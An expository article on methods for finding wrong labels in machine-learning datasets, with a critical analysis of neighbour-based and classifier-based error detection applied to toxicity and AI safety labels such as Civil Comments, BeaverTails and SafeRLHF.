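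Neighbours with a different true label make the dataset look noisier than it is. Suppose that in the running example each neighbour of a harmful text has a 14% chance of being harmless, and each neighbour of a harmless text has a 6% chance of being harmful. Then c₂ falls to 0.178 and c₃ to 0.120. The same algebra gives a = 0.69, b = 0.09 and p = 0.36, which implies that 17% of labels are wrong. The true figure is still 13%, so the method would flag about 400 too many labels in 10,000.

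In the extreme case, neighbours agree no more often than chance. Two labels then both say "harmful" with probability 0.31² = 0.0961 instead of 0.199, and three with probability 0.31³ = 0.0298. The estimate breaks down, because solving the two equations for s gives

s = (c₃ − c₁c₂) / (c₂ − c₁²),

which is now zero divided by zero. The denominator equals p(1 − p)(a − b)², so it is zero if annotators mark harmful and harmless texts as harmful equally often. But it would also be zero if every label were correct and the embedding scattered the texts at random. The counts can't distinguish useless labels from a useless embedding. Agreement only slightly above chance is a problem too, because dividing by a tiny number magnifies any sampling error. (Something close to this breakdown happened when Zhu and colleagues split Anthropic's harmlessness pairs into separate conversations.)

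Error rates are also unlikely to be constant across a whole dataset, since annotators may label insults well and coded threats badly. Zhu and colleagues use a single matrix for each dataset but suggest grouping similar texts and treating the rates as constant within each group. Zhu, Song and Liu did this with images from CIFAR-10, using 300 groups of 250 images.

But the texts in a small group may all have the same true label. Their recorded labels then agree only by chance, and the calculation fails as before. A group therefore has to be small enough for the error rates to be constant but large enough to contain both harmful and harmless texts. Where rows were missing, Zhu, Song and Liu filled them in from the matrix for the whole dataset.

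### How accurate the estimate is on text

On CIFAR-10 with labels from crowdworkers, the estimated matrix put about 5% of each row's probability in the wrong place. Zhu, Wang and Liu found larger errors on text. They took about 160,000 online comments, a tenth of them toxic, changed some labels at known rates and compared the estimated matrix with the one they had used. These are the average errors per entry, in percentage points:

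| Share of labels changed | Neighbour estimate | Estimate with reweighted embeddings | Guessing 0.5 for every entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 14.3 | 9.8 | about 39 |
| 20% | 11.3 | 7.5 | about 30 |
| 40% | 4.8 | 0.8 | about 10 |

The third column uses the paper's method of giving less weight to the uninformative parts of an embedding. Without this weighting, the error at the lowest noise level is larger than the noise itself. If both error rates came out 14 points too high, the method would flag more than twice as many labels as had been changed. The estimate looks better at 40% noise, but its error of 4.8 points is still nearly half the error of a guess.

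Zhu, Wang and Liu suggest that some of the apparent error comes from mistakes already in the data. If 20% of the original labels were wrong and the researchers then flipped a random 10% of all labels, the true noise rate would be 26%, because some flips would correct wrong labels. A perfect estimator would seem to be 16 points off if its result were compared with the 10% they flipped. If they flipped 40%, the true rate would be 44%, and the estimator would seem to be only 4 points off.

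Neighbours with a different true label could produce the same pattern, because they also push the estimate up and matter less at 40% noise, where a comment's recorded label depends only weakly on its true one. Someone would have to relabel a sample of the comments to distinguish the two explanations, because comparing the estimate with the changed labels can't do so.

### The data credibility score

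Zhu and colleagues summarise the matrix in a single number, the data credibility score. It measures how far the matrix T is from I, the matrix for perfect labels, which has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere:

credibility = 1 − ‖T − I‖ / √(2K)

K is the number of classes, and ‖T − I‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding entries of T and I. If T varies across the dataset, the definition uses the average of ‖T − I‖. In the running example, the differences are 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. Their squares add up to 0.10, whose square root is 0.316. With K = 2, √(2K) is 2, so the credibility is 1 − 0.316/2 = 0.84.

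The score runs from 0 to 1, but it isn't the share of correct labels. With two classes, labels assigned by coin flips score 0.5, and labels that are always wrong score 0, even though reversing them all would make them correct.

The score also doesn't account for how common each class is. If annotators mislabeled 10% of harmful texts and 20% of harmless ones, the score would still be 0.84, but 17% of the labels would be wrong instead of 13%.

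### When annotators make the same mistake on similar texts

Shared mistakes can make the estimate wrong as well as the vote, because they make neighbouring labels agree. Suppose annotators all make the same mistakes on every group of similar texts, so that a text and its neighbours always have the same recorded label. If 31% of the labels are "harmful", then c₁, c₂ and c₃ are all 0.31. The roots are 1 and 0, so the estimated matrix shows no label errors and has a credibility of 1, even if 13% of the labels are wrong.

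More realistically, annotators might not understand some slang. Suppose 1,000 of the 3,000 harmful texts in a dataset of 10,000 use this slang and are close together in the embedding. Annotators treat them like harmless texts and mark only 10% of them as harmful. They make mistakes on the other texts at the same rates as before.

The three frequencies are now exactly what they would be if the slang texts were harmless. The estimator finds the same matrix as before, with a = 0.8 and b = 0.1, but concludes that only 20% of texts are harmful:

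| | True figure | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful texts | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| Wrong labels | 2,000 | 1,200 |
| Wrong labels among those that say "harmless" | 1,300 | 400 |
| Credibility | 0.69 | 0.84 |

The estimate misses the 900 slang texts that annotators wrongly marked as harmless, and it counts the other 100, which they correctly marked as harmful, as errors. More data of the same kind wouldn't help. An embedding that placed the slang texts among openly harmful ones might help, because their neighbours would then mostly have "harmful" labels.

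Shared mistakes are plausible in safety data. Zhu and colleagues point out that some annotators call a post harmful only if it contains explicitly offensive words, and that politically biased annotators may mark opposing views as harmful. If similar texts go to different people at random, these differences mostly appear as disagreement between the labels of neighbouring texts, which the estimator can use. But if one person labels a whole batch of similar texts, or nearly everyone has the same bias, the wrong labels agree with each other.

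Preparing the data can also create shared errors. Zhu and colleagues split the longer red-team conversations into single exchanges, gave each exchange the label of the whole conversation, and added them to the dataset. One wrong label can therefore affect several similar texts.

For the same reason, a higher credibility score after cleaning doesn't prove that the labels have improved. Reversing the 100 correct labels on the slang texts would raise the score, because neighbouring labels would agree more.

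## Clusters, training loss and other signs of a wrong label

Methods other than the neighbour vote look at larger groups of texts, at how easily a model learns each label, or at what a language model says when asked to check it:

| Method | What it measures | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour vote | How many of the nearest texts have the same label | An embedding |
| Cluster vote | How common the label is in a group of similar texts | An embedding and a number of groups |
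| Loss curves | How quickly a model learns the label | The loss after every pass through the data |
| Influence | Whether training on one text helps or hurts on another | Gradients from a trained model |
| Confident learning and loss ranking | The probability a classifier gives the label | A classifier that hasn't seen the label |
| Language model as checker | Whether a language model gives the same label | A description of the task |

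### Labels that are rare in their cluster

In the early 2000s, researchers checked the grammatical tags on words by looking for rare labels. If a word nearly always has the same tag when surrounded by the same words, an exception is suspicious. *Annotation Error Detection* points out that this works poorly for whole texts, which seldom repeat word for word. Embeddings let a program group texts that are similar but not identical.

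K-means is a common way to form the groups. It starts with K points in the embedding space, assigns each text to the nearest point, moves each point to the average of its texts, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. A detector can then flag a text's label if fewer than, say, a quarter of the texts in its group share it.

A large cluster, like a large k in a neighbour vote, reduces the effect of random errors but includes less similar texts. Clustering also lets a reviewer look at a whole group of texts at once.

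The flags also depend on what the texts in a group have in common. Take eight invented replies from an assistant, one of which has the wrong label:

| Reply | Recorded label | Flagged when grouped by topic? | Flagged when grouped by harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three replies about choosing and fitting locks | Harmless | No | No |
| Explains how to pick a neighbour's lock | Harmful | Yes | No |
| Explains how to open the lock of someone else's car | Harmless (wrong) | No | Yes |
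| Three replies about forging prescriptions | Harmful | No | No |

Grouping by topic puts the five replies about locks together. Four are labeled "harmless", so the detector flags the fifth, which is correctly labeled "harmful", and misses the error. Grouping by harm puts the five replies that help with a crime together. Four are labeled "harmful", so the detector flags only the fifth, which is the error. General-purpose embeddings tend to group replies by topic.

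Clusters can also show where errors are concentrated. *Where LLM Annotators Fail* (2026) applies K-means to datasets of linked items that a language model labelled, and measures how often the labels for each class are right in each cluster. This requires some trusted labels but doesn't assume that the most common label in a cluster is correct.

### Grouping examples by how a model learns them

A neural network usually learns the correct labels first and memorises the wrong ones later, so the loss tends to fall more slowly for a wrong label. The loss is high when the network gives the recorded label a low probability. Over four passes through the data, a correctly labelled text might have losses of 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.05, and a mislabelled one 1.2, 1.1, 0.7 and 0.1. The two losses are far apart in the first three passes and almost the same in the fourth.

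*CTRL* (Yue and Jha, 2022) records this curve for every example and smooths it. It then runs K-means on the curves, separately for each recorded label because some classes are harder to learn than others, and flags the examples in the cluster with the highest total loss. It can also divide training into several periods, cluster the curves in each one and combine the results by vote.

Yue and Jha tested this method on images and tables, not on text. Developers often train language models for only a few passes over the data, so the loss curves are short. An unusual text with a correct label can also be slow to learn, so a high loss curve doesn't prove the label is wrong.

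Another way to group examples is by their influence on one another. A training step on one text changes the model a little, which may raise or lower its loss on a second text. TracIn estimates this effect by multiplying the two texts' gradients, the directions in which each would push the model's parameters. Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022), in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, turn the influence I into a distance:

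distance(A, B) = 1 − I(A, B) / √(I(A, A) × I(B, B)), or 0 if this is negative.

This is essentially the cosine distance between gradients instead of embeddings. The gradient depends on the label as well as the text, so two nearly identical texts with different labels are far apart, although an ordinary embedding would place them close together.

Yeh and colleagues applied this to AG News, a collection of news stories in four categories, using only stories that their trained models had often misclassified. They found 31 clusters of at least three stories. One cluster contained reports on baseball games between the Red Sox and the Yankees, and another contained reports on the Ryder Cup in golf. The models had classified both clusters as "World" instead of "Sport".

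A cluster like this can reveal a mistake that a neighbour vote wouldn't detect because the neighbours share it, and one rule might fix all the labels. But the flagged stories may be labelled correctly. The models may have misclassified them because similar stories had the wrong label.

### Neighbours in two spaces

*LEMON* (Zhang, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2025) looks for images with the wrong caption. It uses a model such as CLIP, which embeds images and captions in the same space. In one example, a photograph of a train has the caption "This is a plane from the front view".

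LEMON makes three comparisons:

1. It measures the distance between the image and its caption.
2. It finds the most similar images, which mostly show trains, and measures how far their captions are from the plane caption.
3. It finds the most similar captions, which mostly mention planes, and measures how far their images are from the train photograph.

The score is a weighted sum of the three distances, and a high score suggests an error. In the second and third comparisons, LEMON gives less weight to distant neighbours, using the factor e^(−τd), where d is the distance and τ is a setting. If τ is 5, a neighbour at distance 0.1 has a weight of 0.61 and one at 0.5 has 0.08. Neighbours whose own image and caption don't match also get less weight, because they may be errors themselves.

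On three of four captioning datasets, LEMON did better than every other method that needed no training on the task. A few hundred examples with known errors are enough to tune its settings, and fixed settings work almost as well.

LEMON could be applied to prompts and responses instead of images and captions, but it would then find responses that don't fit their prompts, rather than wrong safety labels or preferences. A clear explanation of how to pick a neighbour's lock fits a prompt that asks for one, whether it is labelled safe or unsafe, and both responses in a preference pair usually fit the prompt.

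Searching the prompt and response spaces separately could still be useful. For each preference pair, a method could find similar prompts and check whether the chosen response is more like the responses people chose for those prompts or the ones they rejected.

### Confident learning and loss ranking

Confident learning and loss ranking both use a classifier trained on the recorded labels, including the wrong ones. Because a classifier can memorise a wrong label and repeat it, both methods check each label with a classifier that wasn't trained on it. One way is to divide the dataset into five parts, train on four, make predictions for the fifth, and repeat until all five parts have predictions.

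Loss ranking sorts the texts by their loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives the recorded label. A label with probability 0.9 has a loss of 0.11, and one with probability 0.02 has a loss of 3.9. A reviewer checks the texts with the highest losses first.

Confident learning also allows for the classifier being surer about some classes than others. Suppose texts labelled "harmful" get an average probability of 0.7 of being harmful, and texts labelled "harmless" get an average probability of 0.9 of being harmless. These averages become the thresholds:

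- A text labelled "harmless" with a 0.75 probability of being harmful is above the 0.7 threshold, so the method counts it as probably harmful and flags it.
- A text labelled "harmful" with a 0.85 probability of being harmless is below the 0.9 threshold, so its label stands, even though the classifier disagrees with it.

Counting the texts of each kind gives an estimate of how many labels are wrong, without any assumption about neighbours.

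Chong, Hong and Manning (2022), in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, compared the two approaches. They fine-tuned DeBERTa, a small language model, on each task and ranked the labels by loss, using either one model or the average of three. These are the areas under the precision-recall curve, which summarise precision at every level of recall, with 1 being perfect:

| Dataset | Source of the errors | Confident learning | Loss, one model | Loss, three models |
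|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | Already in the data | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Amazon reviews | Already in the data | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | Dissenting annotators, 5% | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Words in tweets | Dissenting annotators, 5% | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Words in tweets | Crowd majority against experts, 20% | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

On the errors already in the two sets of reviews, the gain was 9 points for Amazon and 36 for IMDB. But confident learning used much simpler classifiers in that comparison. When Chong and colleagues applied it to the same three language models, it scored 0.62 on the sentence pairs and 0.68 on the tweets with 5% errors, almost the same as loss ranking. So the gain came mainly from the better language model. Across 13 language models, those with lower loss on the task were also better at finding errors.

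The IMDB result also depends on what counts as an error. Five crowdworkers read each suspicious review, and the label counted as wrong unless at least three of them agreed with it. Confident learning flagged 1,310 reviews, and 541 of them counted as errors under this rule. At least three workers agreed on a different label for only 183 of these. The workers reached no majority on the other 358, about two thirds, so many of those reviews may have been ambiguous rather than mislabelled.

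### Random flips and human errors

Chong and colleagues' most important finding is that errors made by people are harder to detect than random flips. They created realistic errors from disagreements between annotators, in three ways:

- **Dissenting label:** replace some final labels with a label that one of the annotators had given instead.
- **Dissenting worker:** pick one annotator and use all of that person's labels that differ from the final ones, then pick another until enough labels are wrong.
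- **Crowd majority:** use the crowdworkers' majority label wherever it differs from the experts' label.

Random flips had distinctly high losses on the tweets, where the task was to label each word's part of speech. The human errors in the tweets and the errors that crowdworkers confirmed in IMDB had losses that overlapped much more with those of correct labels. People tend to make mistakes on particular kinds of text, so a model can learn the mistakes as if they were a rule. The trained model stayed accurate on correct labels as the share of random flips rose to 20%, but its accuracy fell steadily as the share of human errors rose.

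The crowd majority errors were the hardest to find. A loss ranking scored 0.48 on them, but a random ranking would score about 0.20 because a fifth of the labels were wrong. With 5% errors, the same method scored 0.66, while a random ranking would score about 0.05.

*Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar difference with images. It measures the AUC, the probability that a wrong label looks more suspicious than a correct one, so 0.5 is chance. With 60% of CIFAR-100's labels changed at random, confident learning had an AUC of 0.97. With 40% changed to one particular similar class, the AUC fell to 0.69, although fewer labels were wrong.

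A full human review of scanned documents suggests that methods such as confident learning can miss many label errors. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) reports that 11.8% of 40,000 labels were wrong or doubtful. Confident learning put the share at between 2% and 6%, depending on the classifier, and with its default settings found less than a quarter of the wrong or doubtful labels.

Treating dissenting labels as errors is reasonable for part-of-speech labels, where experts can usually settle the answer, but riskier for safety labels. If one annotator in five sincerely considers a joke harmful, this method counts that view as an error, and a detector scores better the more reliably it flags minority judgments. Randomly flipping labels avoids this problem but makes detection look easier than it is.

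### Which method works best on text

The best method for finding wrong labels in text depends on how they are distributed. Dang and colleagues compared neighbour methods with classifier probabilities and several gradient methods. Classifier probabilities worked well when the researchers changed labels at random or always replaced one class with a particular other class, but poorly when the examples with changed labels were close together. Neighbour methods did better in that case, and the gradient methods were unstable.

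Dang and colleagues also removed the 20% most suspicious labels from Snippets, the dataset of web search results, and trained BERT again. These are its accuracies in percent:

| How they changed the labels | Nothing removed | Lowest probability removed | Least agreement with neighbours removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 88.6 | 86.1 | 89.4 |
| One class to a particular other class | 82.5 | 87.4 | 85.0 |
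| Close together | 79.4 | 78.0 | 81.5 |

On IMDB, the two methods were within about a point of each other for every kind of error. The neighbour method also had an advantage, because it took its neighbours from a separate set whose labels were apparently unchanged. A developer with only the noisy dataset would have to rely on neighbours whose labels may also be wrong.

Li and colleagues tested what happens once a language model has memorised the wrong labels. They used AG News with labels from people, 38% of them wrong, and three other text datasets with 40% of labels changed at random. Averaging their results over the models gives these AUCs:

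| Method | Human errors | Random flips |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour vote | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Loss | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Gradient pattern | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| TracIn | 0.84 | 0.72 |

The columns come from different tasks, so they don't show that human errors are easier to find. Li and colleagues' own gradient pattern method checks whether a text's gradient would look more typical of its class if the text had a different label. TracIn needs copies of the model saved during training.

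The neighbour vote and the loss were barely better than chance, but both relied on a model that had memorised the errors. The vote used that model's vectors. Li and colleagues didn't test SimiFeat, which avoids this problem. Chong and colleagues avoided it by calculating the loss on held-out texts. Their method has the best evidence for finding human errors in text, although they didn't compare it with a neighbour vote.

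Large language models can check labels without any training on the dataset. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) gave four models, including GPT-4, texts labelled as supported or unsupported by a source. When the models' combined answer differed from the label, two experts decided which was right. The answer differed from 39% of the labels in a summarisation dataset and 23% in a paraphrasing dataset, but only 43% and 28% of these mismatches were label errors. When the models were more than 95% confident, over two thirds of the mismatches were label errors. The experts didn't check labels that matched the models' answer, so the number of errors the models missed is unknown.

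Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, found that an influence method detected deliberately reversed preference pairs better than GPT-4o did. They took 15,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons and reversed some so that the labels favoured longer or more flattering responses. They then estimated whether each pair raised a reward model's loss on a small set of trusted pairs. However, they had chosen the trusted pairs to oppose the bias they were looking for, such as pairs in which people preferred the shorter response, and a developer may not know which bias to expect.

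Min and colleagues also applied the method to the original data, and human annotators judged 47 of 100 flagged pairs to be mislabelled. A random sample would probably have contained some mislabelled pairs too, since Anthropic's researchers disagreed with the crowdworkers on about 37% of comparisons.

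## What neighbour methods found in safety labels on single texts

The largest test of a neighbour method on safety labels is Zhu and colleagues' audit, released with Docta, a free tool that runs their method. They flagged 2% to 12% of the labels on single texts, changed them, and reported that classifiers usually scored higher afterwards. But human annotators re-checked a sample of the changes to toxicity labels and agreed with fewer than half.

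### How they built the datasets

The audit used SimiFeat's ranking version with all-mpnet-base-v2, the general-purpose embedding model described earlier, which has no special training on harm. It needs one label per text, so Zhu and colleagues turned every dataset into texts labelled either harmful or harmless:

- Civil Comments records, for seven categories, what share of a comment's annotators applied each one. A comment counted as harmful at 30% for toxicity, but at only 10% for five of the other six categories, including obscenity and threats. This gave seven datasets.
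- BeaverTails already has a safe or unsafe label for each question and answer.
- SafeRLHF has two responses to each prompt, each with its own safety label, so every entry became two texts.
- The red-team data has whole conversations and, as mentioned earlier, single exchanges that share their conversation's label.

The eleventh dataset consists of single conversations split from Anthropic's harmlessness pairs. One conversation in each pair had to be labelled "harmful" even if both were harmless, and the method flagged 15.11% of the dataset's labels. Without this dataset, the average share of flagged labels across datasets falls from 6.16% to 5.27%.

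### What they flagged

The table gives the share of labels flagged in each of the other ten datasets, next to the two error rates from the estimated noise transition matrix. All the figures are percentages.

| Dataset | Labels flagged | Harmless texts recorded as harmful (estimate) | Harmful texts recorded as harmless (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments: toxicity | 4.82 | 29.7 | 22.7 |
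| Civil Comments: severe toxicity | 5.40 | 26.5 | 35.7 |
| Civil Comments: obscenity | 2.22 | 36.9 | 27.4 |
| Civil Comments: sexually explicit | 2.35 | 34.1 | 12.7 |
| Civil Comments: identity attack | 5.74 | 27.1 | 17.9 |
| Civil Comments: insult | 4.39 | 30.4 | 22.0 |
| Civil Comments: threat | 3.95 | 32.9 | 18.4 |
| BeaverTails | 6.96 | 15.4 | 11.1 |
| SafeRLHF | 4.46 | 12.5 | 10.7 |
| Red-team | 12.36 | 17.4 | 18.7 |

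Zhu and colleagues list dozens of flagged texts. These four show how much the flags vary in quality:

| Text | Recorded label | Changed to | Was the recorded label wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An assistant suggests narrowing the gap between rich and poor with a higher minimum wage and taxes on the wealthy | Unsafe | Safe | Almost certainly |
| A commenter calls another reader "shallow and egotistical" | Non-toxic | Toxic | Probably |
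| An assistant describes the best tools for picking a lock | Safe | Unsafe | Arguable |
| An assistant explains how vaccines supposedly cause autism, then adds that no evidence proves it | Unsafe | Safe | Probably not |

The lock answer would help a burglar, but also a locksmith or someone who is locked out. In the same dataset, the method changed instructions for siphoning petrol from "unsafe" to "safe". A thief could use either answer, so it is hard to read the guidelines in a way that supports both changes.

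Some flagged errors come from how labels were assigned rather than from an annotator's mistake. One red-team exchange, in which the user wants help with a plan and the assistant asks what kind of help, was labelled "harmful", probably because the conversation it came from had that label. ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about social groups, has a similar problem. *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025), which re-annotates five toxicity datasets, found ToxiGen's labels particularly noisy because each statement had received the label of its prompt.

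### Why the estimates and the flags don't match

The overall noise rate can't be lower than the smaller of the two error rates. The estimates for toxicity therefore imply that at least 22.7% of labels are wrong, but the method changed only 4.82%. The method is supposed to flag as many labels as it estimates to be wrong, yet in every row of the table the share it flagged is below the smaller error rate.

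Zhu and colleagues think the method is cautious and leaves many errors in place. After cleaning, the estimated error rates for toxicity were still 24.4% and 14.3%. If Docta keeps only the flags that most of its runs agree on, as SimiFeat does, it would also drop many borderline flags.

But the estimates are probably too high as well, and for Civil Comments they can't be right. If annotators had recorded 29.7% of harmless comments and 77.3% of harmful ones as toxic, then at least 29.7% of all comments would have that label. Harmless comments actually outnumber harmful ones by about ten to one, so the real share is around 9%. (In another calculation, Zhu and colleagues put it at 14%, which is still less than half of 29.7%.)

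Neighbours with different true labels raise the estimate, but they are probably not the only cause here, because a valid solution to the equations for two labels reproduces the share of "harmful" labels exactly, even if the neighbours are badly matched. The search for the best matrix may have stopped too early or used a sample with a higher share of toxic comments than the full dataset.

The estimates for BeaverTails and SafeRLHF don't have this problem. They are also closer to the share of flagged labels, though still about twice that share.

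### When one vote makes a comment harmful

Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, examined 1.25 million Civil Comments and found that 66% had exactly four annotators. One vote out of four is 25%, so a single annotator was enough to pass the 10% threshold and label a comment "obscene" or a "threat". The threshold for toxicity was 30%, so two of the four had to agree.

A one-vote rule can produce many doubtful labels. Yue and Vance compared single annotators with the majority of the other people who read the same comment. When the majority considered a comment non-toxic, a single annotator called it toxic 6.5% of the time. If four annotators each did this independently, at least one would call the comment toxic 24% of the time, and two or more would do so 2% of the time. These figures would be lower for rarer categories such as threats, but a one-vote rule would still give many more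 "harmful" labels than a two-vote rule.

Suppose a comment is labelled "harmful" because one of four annotators found it obscene, but most of its neighbours are labelled "harmless". Changing its label to "harmless" replaces that annotator's judgement with that of the other three, though the annotator may have recognised a slur the others didn't know. The label "harmful" also doesn't show whether one annotator chose it or all four did.

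Changing a label from "harmless" to "harmful" overrules even more people. With four annotators and a 10% threshold, a comment is "harmless" only if nobody applied the category, so the change contradicts all four annotators based on labels that other people gave to other comments. Civil Comments still contains the original vote shares, so a developer can check them before accepting a change.

The Civil Comments annotators also saw each comment without the one it replied to. *Protect* (2025), which relabels public safety data with the help of a language model, cites controlled studies in which annotators who ignored the context mislabelled about 5% of posts. A neighbour method that also uses only the comment is unlikely to find these errors.

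### Training on the cleaned labels

Zhu and colleagues trained two small language models, BERT and GPT-2, on the original labels and again on the cleaned ones. In the first test, they checked the models trained on original labels against original labels, and those trained on cleaned labels against cleaned labels. In the second, the consensus test, they used only the texts whose original and cleaned labels matched.

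These are BERT's results in percent. They are F1 scores for Civil Comments and accuracies for the three conversation datasets.

| Dataset | First test: original labels | First test: cleaned labels | Consensus test: trained on original | Consensus test: trained on cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 69.8 | 73.5 | 72.5 | 74.3 |
| Severe toxicity | 7.9 | 46.5 | 8.3 | 26.5 |
| Obscenity | 53.2 | 50.9 | 54.4 | 55.5 |
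| Sexually explicit | 50.1 | 65.7 | 55.5 | 60.0 |
| Identity attack | 49.8 | 69.3 | 55.4 | 64.8 |
| Insult | 69.9 | 71.4 | 71.9 | 73.7 |
| Threat | 34.2 | 60.8 | 37.6 | 51.0 |
| BeaverTails | 88.4 | 92.1 | 91.6 | 92.1 |
| SafeRLHF | 86.0 | 91.4 | 90.2 | 91.3 |
| Red-team | 79.3 | 82.1 | 82.1 | 82.9 |

Cleaning lowered both models' F1 for obscenity on the first test, from 53.2 to 50.9 for BERT and from 51.5 to 50.6 for GPT-2, although Zhu and colleagues write that it consistently improved the results. Both models did improve on obscenity on the consensus test. Cleaning made little difference to the conversation datasets, where neither model gained more than 1.1 points on the consensus test and GPT-2 gained only 0.1 on the red-team data.

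The first test is circular, because labels that have been changed to match their neighbours are easier to predict. Suppose 1,000 texts are all labelled correctly, but 100 of them have different labels from similar texts. A classifier that has learned the general pattern gets 900 right. If cleaning changes the 100 unusual labels to match their neighbours, a classifier trained and tested on the new labels gets all 1,000 right, even though 100 of those labels are now wrong.

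The consensus test would miss this damage too, because it leaves out the 100 changed texts and both classifiers get the other 900 right. The cleaning method can still bias this test, though Zhu and colleagues argue that it cannot. The test avoids rewritten labels, but the cleaning method still determines which texts are left out, and leaving out these contested texts makes the test easier. With the same training, BERT's accuracy on BeaverTails rose from 88.4% to 91.6% when the researchers switched to the consensus test.

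The large gains on rare categories could also arise simply because the classifier predicts those categories more often. A classifier for severe toxicity with an F1 of 8% is either missing nearly all the severe comments or raising a great many false alarms. If it is missing them, extra "harmful" labels in the training data would make it predict severe toxicity more often, which could raise F1 even if many of the extra labels were wrong. Lowering the original classifier's threshold for calling a comment harmful might have a similar effect without changing any labels.

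### What human annotators thought of the changes

Zhu and colleagues also asked in-house annotators to check the toxicity labels of 2,000 comments, half flagged and half not. BERT's F1 against these human labels rose from 47.3 to 53.9 after training on cleaned data, and GPT-2's rose from 41.3 to 55.2. This test gives better evidence than the other two because its labels didn't come from the cleaning method.

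The annotators agreed with only 415 of the 1,000 changes, a precision of about 42%. Of these changes, 903 were from "non-toxic" to "toxic", and the annotators supported 342 of them (38%). They supported 73 of the 97 changes in the other direction (75%). Making all 1,000 changes would therefore correct 415 labels and introduce 585 errors.

F1 can improve anyway, because it gives no credit for correctly recognising harmless comments. The difference is clear if the labels of the 1,000 flagged comments are themselves scored against the annotators' judgments:

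| Labels used | Labels matching the annotators | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 585 | 0.10 |
| Cleaned | 415 | 0.54 |
| "Toxic" for every comment | 366 | 0.54 |

The original labels match the annotators more often, but they mark as toxic only 24 of the 366 comments that the annotators considered toxic. The cleaned labels catch 342 of them, but also mark as toxic 561 comments that the annotators considered non-toxic. Labelling every comment toxic would give practically the same F1 as the cleaned labels. The flagged comments also make up half of this test but less than 5% of the dataset, so they affect the result far more than they would across the whole dataset. The cleaned labels' higher F1 therefore doesn't show that most of the changes were right.

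The annotators also disagreed with 189 of the 1,000 labels that the method had not flagged. Zhu and colleagues report that the method found 415 of 604 errors, a "hit rate" of 69%, but that rate depends on half the sample being flagged. In 100,000 comments from the full dataset, the method would flag about 4,800 labels, and the annotators would reject about 2,000 of those and about 18,000 of the rest. Judged by the annotators' answers, the method's recall is about 10%, and about 20% of all the toxicity labels are wrong.

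A reviewer checking flagged comments would still find a wrong label 42% of the time, compared with 20% for comments picked at random, and so would need about half as many checks to find the same number of errors. Zhu and colleagues estimate that the method saves about 90% of the work, but they count only toxic comments labelled "non-toxic" and assume these make up 3% of the data.

Many of the rejected labels may reflect disagreement about what is toxic rather than mistakes. The error rates Yue and Vance report for single annotators imply that an annotator disagrees with the majority of the others on about 9% of comments. The in-house annotators may also have been stricter or more lenient than the original ones.

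A second check by Zhu and colleagues was much more favourable. They sampled 200 texts from each of three datasets, and a human annotator decided the correct labels after reading explanations from ChatGPT. These are the percentages of labels that matched the annotator's decisions:

| Dataset | Before cleaning | After cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments: toxicity | 91.0 | 95.3 |
| BeaverTails | 89.3 | 95.9 |
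| SafeRLHF | 91.5 | 96.6 |

Changing 4.8% of the toxicity labels would gain 4.3 points only if about 94% of the changes were right, which is hard to reconcile with the 42% from the larger check. But a sample of 200 comments would contain only about ten flagged ones, too few to estimate precision well.

ChatGPT may also have influenced the annotator. Yue and Vance found that language models tend to mistake comments that address someone as "you" for toxic ones. Among comments that the crowd considered non-toxic, Claude Haiku 5.5 labelled 12% of those without a "you" as toxic, but 51% of those with four or more. For a single human annotator, the figures were 6% and 10%. All seven language models they tested had this bias, but they did not test ChatGPT. If ChatGPT has the same bias, it would tend to confirm changes from "non-toxic" to "toxic", which are most of the changes Docta made. Such a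 bias could also have affected a further test in which ChatGPT settled the disputed labels and BERT's F1 rose from 65.7 to 73.3.

### Later audits of safety labels

More recent audits have mostly used language models and human reviewers. They help show how common errors are in safety data, but they don't test the neighbour vote.

In *CourtGuard*, Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (2026) had language models debate whether a response broke a written safety policy. One model argued that it did, another defended the response, and a third gave the verdict. When the verdict contradicted the dataset's label, three people reviewed the label and changed it only if they all agreed with the verdict. The reviewers changed 14.67% of the labels in a small sample from BeaverTails and 14.44% in 270 conversations sampled from ToxicChat, a collection of real chats with an assistant.

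The figure for BeaverTails is about twice the share that Docta flagged, but many of these changes don't correct label errors. Suleymanov and colleagues judged the responses by policies from OpenAI and MLCommons, an industry group, whereas the original annotators had followed BeaverTails' own guidelines. They acknowledge that a changed label doesn't necessarily mean the original was wrong. In ToxicChat, for example, some of the assistant's replies were empty. The original label could reflect the user's toxic message, but the new policy covered only the reply, so empty replies counted as safe.

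Other changes look like real corrections under either standard. One BeaverTails answer describes foxglove as a garden plant with medical uses and warns that it can be poisonous. The reviewers changed its label from "unsafe" to "safe".

This audit is partly circular too. The reviewers looked only at labels that differed from CourtGuard's, so every change turned one of its apparent mistakes into a correct answer. The accuracy of one version of CourtGuard on BeaverTails rose from 75% to 89%. But the accuracy of WildGuard, a classifier that wasn't used to choose the labels, also rose, from 80% to 89%, which suggests that many of the changes were sensible.

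Error rates vary widely in datasets that language models helped to label:

- *ShieldCLIP* (2026) compared automatic safety labels with the majority view of three annotators on 1,000 pairs of generated images and captions. The labels differed from the majority for 14% of captions and 19% of images.
- *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) reports a check of 4,500 images, requests and responses during the construction of a safety dataset. The reviewers judged 5.7% of them incorrect.
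- *ATBench* (2026) covers records of what AI agents did during a task. Five reviewers checked the whole dataset after automatic filtering. They changed only five safe or unsafe verdicts, but made 165 corrections to more detailed labels, such as the source of the risk and the way the agent failed.

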